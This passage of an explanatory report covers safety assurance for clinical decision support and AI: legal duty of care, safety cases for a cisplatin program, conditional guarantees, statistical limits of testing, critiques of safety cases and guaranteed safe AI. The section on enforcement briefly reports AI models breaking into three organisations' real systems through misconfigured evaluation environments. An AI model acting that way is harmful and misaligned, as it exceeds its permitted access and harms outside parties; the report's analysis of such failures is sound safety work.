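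The rules are less settled for learned models outside medicine. Engineers who build control and protection systems rely on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. According to Fox and Thomson, the software industry was already widely adopting it by 2003. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, discusses how AI fits in and lists hazard analysis and risk assessment among the things a safety-related system must have. Its working group included former inspectors from Britain's nuclear and workplace safety regulators.

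Developers of learned models run into trouble after the hazard analysis, when they have to provide evidence that the model is safe. Traditional safety arguments rely on proving that a system behaves predictably and safely in all its functions. Developers build learned models using very different methods from those the conventional standards recommend. The IET's group concludes that they cannot demonstrate compliance with conventional good practice and will need other arguments. It gives advice on those arguments under ten headings, including data, security and human factors. The group acknowledges that engineers have not yet agreed on good practice and that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

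British regulators still expect a developer in this position to demonstrate, where necessary, that its system is safe. With an established technology, the developer normally does so by conforming to standards. Where no standards exist, it can argue from first principles, and the IET's group recommends a precautionary approach when the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is great.

### Duty of care

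A supplier that no standard covers may still be held legally responsible for its system. In 2003, Fox and Thomson found no case law in Europe, the United States or elsewhere on who is responsible when a decision support system gives bad advice. They consulted risk managers at Cancer Research UK and an independent legal adviser, who thought a court would almost certainly find that the supplier owed a duty of care to patients harmed by the system and to clinicians who used it in good faith.

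Suppose a research group writes the cisplatin program and leaves gentamicin off its list of kidney-damaging drugs. A company licenses the program and sells it to a hospital, where a clinician follows its advice and a patient loses kidney function. According to the opinion Fox and Thomson report, the research group would owe the patient a duty of care, and the company probably would too, although it wrote none of the rules. The clinician remains responsible for using independent judgement. Whether any of them was negligent would depend on how carefully each had worked.

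Many suppliers tried to protect themselves with a disclaimer. One that Fox and Thomson quote offers the software "without any warranty as to quality", fitness for any purpose, completeness or accuracy. Their legal adviser thought such wording gave limited protection, even if users had to accept it before using the software. One reason to doubt it is that the patient never agreed to the terms, even if the clinician did. Insurance can cover some of the cost of a claim but cannot restore a supplier's reputation.

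Fox and Thomson argue that a supplier's best defence is a documented process. If the developers can show that they looked for hazards systematically and dealt with what they found, a later accident looks more like bad luck than negligence. They also advise suppliers to comply with accepted standards, but in 2003 there appeared to be none for decision support. The NHS standards have since filled much of that gap for health software in England.

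Good records can also be used as evidence against the people who keep them. If the hazard log says that the program might use an outdated weight, and nobody acted on it, the patient's lawyers will have little left to prove. A company that searched less thoroughly for hazards to avoid creating such evidence would be unwise if the courts expect a systematic search, and a standard that requires one makes that choice even harder to defend.

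Fox and Thomson also wanted suppliers to develop a safety culture. They suggest putting a statement of safety policy in employment contracts and considering compliance with safety procedures in staff assessments. Ideally, everyone involved in supplying the system would have some experience of clinical settings. A programmer who has watched a nurse prepare an infusion might think to ask what happens when the patient's recorded weight is out of date.

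This legal opinion is more than 20 years old and came from an informal study for a British charity that itself developed decision support systems. It is a reasonable account of how a court might have approached the question at the time, but a supplier today would need current advice for its own country.

### Rules for hazards that nobody has met

Technical standards record what committees have learned from earlier accidents and analyses, so a company can comply fully with a standard and still overlook a danger the committee never considered. Sujan and colleagues distinguish between rules that treat a product as safe if it meets specific technical standards and rules that require an argument about the product's own risks. The second kind copes better with novelty because developers have to look for hazards in their particular system, such as the problem of Welsh emergency calls, which is unlikely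 to have appeared on a general checklist.

Requiring an argument does not completely solve the problem, because developers can only argue about hazards they have found, and the reviewer may not think of any others. Familiar hazards are also much easier to write about. A team can produce 20 convincing pages on incorrect doses, with test results, but have almost nothing to say about a danger it only suspects. A reviewer who rewards thorough evidence may therefore unintentionally encourage the team to focus on hazards it already understands.

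Fixed requirements are easier to check, and a small supplier knows in advance what it has to do. It seems sensible to use them for hazards shared by every product of a given type, such as a missing warning about kidney damage, and to require a separate argument for whatever is new about each product.

Stricter rules can also lead to deaths if they delay a system that would have prevented mistakes. Patkar and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850,000 medical errors a year in NHS hospitals lead to some 40,000 deaths. Decision support could prevent only some of these errors, and given the results of the trials in working practices, we should not assume that it would prevent many. Still, because delay may cause harm, regulators as well as developers have good reason to match the effort to the risk, as Fox and Thomson proposed.

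## What can the combined assurance guarantee?

The developers of the cisplatin program now have a list of hazards, a set of constraints and obligations, a monitor and test results. A safety case combines these into one argument that the program is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, which none of them shows on its own.

### A safety case for one clinic

Bloomfield and Rushby divide such a case into claims, evidence and argument. *Claims* are statements about the system or its surroundings. *Evidence* consists of observations, measurements or experiments that support some of the claims. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through smaller claims, to the main one. A much shortened case for the cisplatin program might look like this:

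The first claim is that the program is acceptably safe for planning cisplatin treatment in this clinic. The argument for it is that the team looked for hazards systematically and controls each one it found.

  CLAIM 2   The list of hazards is good enough to rely on.
  ARGUMENT  Two teams used methods with different starting
            points, and neither found much that the other missed.
  EVIDENCE  HAZOP and STPA records; hospital incident reports

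  CLAIM 3   No patient gets gentamicin during cisplatin treatment
            or just after it, unless a doctor gives a good reason.
  ARGUMENT  The constraint covers the whole period of danger, and
            a separate monitor applies it to every order.
  EVIDENCE  Pharmacist's review of the period; proof that the rule
            detects every overlap; monitor test log

  CLAIM 4   Patients get fluid before cisplatin, or closer kidney
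            monitoring if staff miss the deadline.
  ARGUMENT  The program reminds the nurse and alerts a doctor if
            the fluid is late.
  EVIDENCE  Timing tests; audit of 200 infusions in a supervised trial
```

A reviewer can start at the top claim and keep asking why, so the arguments matter as much as the evidence. If the team had attached the monitor's test log directly to the claim about gentamicin, a reviewer would learn that the monitor had stopped 400 test orders, but not why those 400 were the right ones to try. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find this fault in a published framework for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The framework uses only evidence, with no argument, to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

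Fox and Thomson want the case to describe the HAZOP study's method and scope as well as its results. They also want users to be able to open a summary from within the program and get the full case on request. A doctor who opened the summary might learn, for example, that the program does not check for allergies.

Larger cases are easier to follow as diagrams, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) provides a common way to draw them.

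The team should start writing the case at the beginning of the project. Despotou and colleagues found that building one for their emergency department helped them to identify missing evidence and plan how to get it. The cisplatin team might realise before writing any code that nobody has established how long the danger to the kidneys lasts. Feakins and colleagues also want developers to maintain the case until the system goes out of service. They complain that developers of frontier AI mostly use safety cases to argue, after development, that tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because the test aircraft didn't crash.

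### The guarantee and its conditions

If the whole argument holds, it supports a conditional guarantee. The system will not cause any identified hazard, provided that:

1. the team found all the hazards
2. the rules capture them
3. the facts supplied to the program are true
4. the enforcement works
5. people use the system as the team assumed.

A guarantee about identified hazards can hold even if some hazards were missed, but a missed hazard can still harm the patient, so the guarantee is of limited use to her unless the list is nearly complete. It also covers only harm that the system causes. If a nurse takes the wrong vial from a cupboard, the patient may be harmed even though the guarantee holds.

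**Were all the hazards found?** Reviewers can judge this but cannot prove it, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to check against. Comparisons of hazard analyses suggest that a single analysis will miss some. Bloomfield and Rushby add that analysts often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, including the machine and its immediate users but not the organisation around them. They cite a study that applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised social and organisational hazards in both. To judge the hazard analysis of the cisplatin program, a reviewer can ask who took part, how long they spent and whether they talked to the ward pharmacist.

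Developers can prove part of the claim that the rules capture the hazards. If they have written the gentamicin rule in a formal language, a tool may be able to prove that the program rejects every order that overlaps with the period of danger. But the tool may run out of time. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the time needed for automated deduction generally grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem, so developers sometimes have to accept a partial analysis.

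The proof takes the length of the period as given. If the developers entered seven days and the kidneys need ten, the program will correctly enforce the wrong rule. Choosing the number is a medical judgement. Despotou and colleagues similarly point out that conclusions drawn from an unrealistic model of a hospital service may be irrelevant.

**Are the facts true?** The hospital can estimate how often they are wrong. If it weighs 500 patients and finds that the program has a seriously outdated weight for ten of them, the estimated error rate for weight is 2 per cent. The hospital still won't know which of tomorrow's patients will be affected.

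Some facts never reach the record. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) discusses the AI Clinician, the learned system for treating sepsis. Patients lose some fluid in ways that staff cannot record electronically, so the system could recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. A monitor that read the same record would not detect the problem, although a clinician at the bedside would notice it.

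Bloomfield and Rushby observe that safety checks do no good when they are run against a faulty model of the world. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A perfect rule against hitting pedestrians would not have saved her. Where a learned recogniser supplies the facts, its error rate limits the guarantee in the same way.

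**Does the enforcement work?** For a small monitor with a few fixed rules, engineers can prove that the code implements the rules and that the rest of the software cannot interfere with the monitor. They can also measure how often the hardware fails. The proofs still depend on assumptions about the monitor's surroundings, such as that every order passes through it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how misconfigured test environments, which the company wrongly believed had no internet access, let its models break into the real systems of three organisations. The hospital can test its own assumption by sending a dangerous dummy order by every available route, including a paper form on a Sunday night.

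Sometimes it is easier to change the job than to prove more about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI at the boundary. They also suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer has to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, a chemotherapy unit could stock no gentamicin, so that a mistaken order has to go through the main pharmacy.

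Before launch, the team can only judge whether people will use the system as assumed, perhaps with the help of a trial. After launch, it can measure how they use it. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for clinicians. If they take the time to form their own opinion of each case, the system adds little, but if they accept its advice blindly, they no longer provide a check. Overall safety depends on which they do, so the team cannot assure the program in isolation from its users.

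People's behaviour also changes after a system is introduced. Doctors who checked every dose in the first month may check one in ten by the end of the year, making the safety case's assumption about checking false even though the software hasn't changed. Habli and colleagues therefore want developers to update safety cases from experience in use. One way is to use what Bloomfield and Rushby call *safety performance indicators*, measurements that test the smaller claims in a case and give early warning about the larger ones. The clinic could track how many cisplatin orders rely on a kidney test more than two days old, or how often doctors dismiss an alert within three seconds.

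Suppose the reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each of the five conditions. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent. If a condition fails, the argument no longer rules out harm to a patient, although harm may not follow.

Such figures are useful for showing how doubts accumulate, but for little else. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

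### The risk from hazards nobody found

Suppose that the hazards on the team's list account for 90 per cent of the original risk, and that enforcement stops 99 per cent of that. The share of the risk that remains is

1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 0.109, or 10.9 per cent.

Ten points of this come from hazards that nobody found, and only 0.9 of a point from failures of enforcement. The team could improve one or the other:

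| Risk covered by the analysis | Share of that risk stopped | Original risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 10.01% |
| 95% | 99% | 5.95% |

Making enforcement a hundred times more reliable barely reduces the total risk, whereas finding half of the risk that the analysis missed almost halves the total. It is still tempting to keep improving the monitor, because the team can measure enforcement and show the improvement to a reviewer but cannot measure what its analysis missed.

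The 90 per cent is a share of the risk, not of the number of hazards. A team could find 19 of 20 hazards and still miss most of the risk if only the twentieth could kill people.

The calculation also leaves out two effects of safeguards, which would change the result in opposite directions. Some safeguards protect against dangers that nobody foresaw. For example, a fixed maximum dose in the infusion pump will stop a large overdose whatever caused it. But safeguards also introduce new hazards that the team has to analyse, such as a monitor delaying an urgent antibiotic.

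### How much can testing show?

If nobody can be sure that the analysis was complete, developers can test the finished program on a large number of cases. This catches some hazards that the analysts missed, but the number of cases needed makes it difficult.

Let *p* be the chance that the program fails on any one case. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would have made the run only 5 per cent likely:

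(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For the 144 error-free prescriptions in the LISA experiment, this gives about 2 per cent. A team needs about 30,000 cases with no failures to support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000. A clinic that treats 20 patients a week with cisplatin would take nearly 29 years to collect that many.

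A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim now requires about 47,000 cases. Repairing the fault also creates a new version of the program, which the earlier cases did not test. To rely on those cases, the developers would have to argue that the repair changed nothing else, which is easier with written rules than with a retrained model.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and representative. Thirty orders for the same patient are not 30 independent cases. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must draw the cases at random from actual use of the system, reproduce its real surroundings, and judge each result correctly. The future must also resemble the past, which is a demanding assumption in medicine.

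Even a perfectly representative sample gives little evidence about unusual patients. If one patient in 1,000 has a single kidney, a test of 30,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if the system fails on none of those 30, the upper bound on its failure rate for such patients is still about 10 per cent. The team can add more of them to the test, but only if it has already identified them as a group that might be at risk.

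Aviation has a much stricter target. Catastrophic failures must be so rare that none is expected in the working life of an aircraft type, or about one in a billion flying hours. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another *n* hours. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to show that a system meets the target. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century.

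Aircraft do meet the target, because engineers have other evidence about them. Suppose that examining a system's design and construction makes engineers 95 per cent confident that it has no faults of the relevant kind. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a conservative calculation in which *n* hours without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more. If the first aircraft in service will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to begin. Each year without a failure then supports a prediction for the next, when the fleet will fly more hours. The earliest passengers take a somewhat greater risk, though the evidence still supports taking it.

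This is a good argument for written rules, because people can examine them in ways they cannot yet examine a learned model. But the cisplatin program would get only part of the benefit. Engineers might be 95 per cent confident that its software has no serious faults. It is much harder to see how anyone could be that confident that its knowledge base includes every drug interaction it should.

### The case against safety cases

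Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks it is a mistake to ask developers to argue for the safety of their own system. She looked into safety cases after advising the American presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing them as the solution, and published a critical paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that sets out to show that its cisplatin program is safe will find plenty of tests that the program passes. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) wrote that reviewers have the same bias, and that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

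She also objected that no regulator can be expert in every kind of argument a company might make. Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore oil and gas installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, so American regulators could not have given each safety case the same attention. She added that advocates had produced little evidence that the method works better than detailed rules, and that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry, relies on them.

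Critics of safety cases usually cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says that the inquiry's report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". The Nimrod is one case, so it doesn't show how often safety cases fail.

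Defenders of safety cases accept some of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject criticisms that rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write the case only at the end, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at the University of York, replied to Leveson in the mailing-list discussion that detailed rules still require judgement, because someone has to decide whether they suit the system, and that a safety case at least records this decision. He saw no reason why a properly written case should do worse than detailed rules, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently wrote safety cases properly. He compared this to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, which at some point can no longer be called safe.

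People disagree about how serious the bias is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or impossible to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contribution to the mailing list, an engineer who knew many assessors reported seeing no sign of systematic bias in their work, and said that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. This is one person's experience, and people are not good at noticing a bias they may share.

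The best reply to Leveson is to make the case record the doubts about itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, aim for confidence that is *indefeasible*, which means roughly that no further information would overturn the conclusion. To get there, developers have to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and write down how they dealt with each. The cisplatin team's list might include these:

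| Claim | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects recent doses of gentamicin | The ward's drug record may stop arriving at the weekend | The monitor holds cisplatin orders if the record is more than an hour old |
| The list of kidney-damaging drugs is complete | A new drug may reach the ward before anyone reviews it | The program refers orders for unreviewed drugs to a pharmacist |
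| Doctors read the warning | They may click through it | None yet; the clinic will audit overrides after three months |

The last row is the most useful to a reviewer, who can decide whether the clinic should open with that doubt unresolved.

This doesn't fully answer Leveson, because a team that wants its program approved can fill the list with doubts it knows how to resolve. The hospital would do better to have people who gain nothing from the launch write the list. A more drastic proposal was to replace the safety case with a *risk case*, but Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it.

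Researchers could test whether a list of doubts helps reviewers. Rae suggested experiments on which errors reviewers tend to miss, whether an explicit argument makes weaknesses easier to find, and whether reviewers do worse if they have been led to expect a safe system. One could plant ten errors in a safety case, give half of the reviewers a list of doubts, and count how many errors each group found. Much of this debate still rests on anecdote, which is surprising given how much industries spend on safety cases.

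### Guarantees for more general systems

All five conditions get harder to meet as a system's job gets broader. John Fox took this view in 2014 when Muehlhauser asked him whether we would work out how to make artificial general intelligence safe. He thought HAZOP was probably adequate for a robot with a small repertoire, such as one that does household chores or fetches things in a hospital, with formal specification and model checking available where software failure would be intolerable. He also expected existing techniques to help make specialist AI systems reliable in situations their designers can anticipate.

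A general system is meant to handle situations its designers did not anticipate, so they cannot list the hazards in advance. Fox pointed out that medicine is so vast that even very experienced doctors make significant numbers of errors, and asked whether a machine with the same breadth could be any different. He said he was optimistic, but saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a clinical superintelligence, let alone a system used in many fields. He thought such guarantees might be impossible even in principle, and noted that nobody had yet defined "safe" in computational terms.

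Ten years later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, took a more hopeful view. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as the infrastructure we already regulate strictly, and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to produce evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. The proposal has three main parts:

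- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For cisplatin, the world model would predict what each dose does to the patient's kidneys and tumour, the specification would limit the acceptable chance of kidney failure, and the verifier would prove that the program never recommends a dose that exceeds that limit. The proof could cover a very large range of possible patients, including combinations that 30,000 test cases would miss. It could also quantify the remaining risk, for which the cisplatin team's safety case gives only a judgement.

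The guarantee is still conditional, however. Someone has to decide whether the specification covers everything that matters, and the proof is only as reliable as the world model. A model of how kidneys respond to cisplatin would come from data on past patients, so its accuracy would have to be measured, and the limits on testing would apply to that measurement too. The main gain is that the assumptions are stated precisely enough for other people to challenge them.

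Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer to guard a learned model with simpler systems, are sceptical of proposals for guaranteed safe AI and still describe them as speculative in the June 2025 edition of their report.

Results so far cover much narrower problems. The calendar policies that Doshi and colleagues checked prevented leaks in a small model with a limited number of steps, and NOMOS verifies checks on an agent's tool calls. Neither result depends on a world model, which would predict what happens in the world after the call. No published work appears to give a general-purpose system the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

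Their approach may well succeed first in environments that are simple or built to be predictable, such as a fixed block of airspace for a drone. Medicine will be harder, because a system that could propose a new drug for the cisplatin patient would need a world model that covers a drug nobody has taken, and the only way to check that part of the model is to give the drug to someone.
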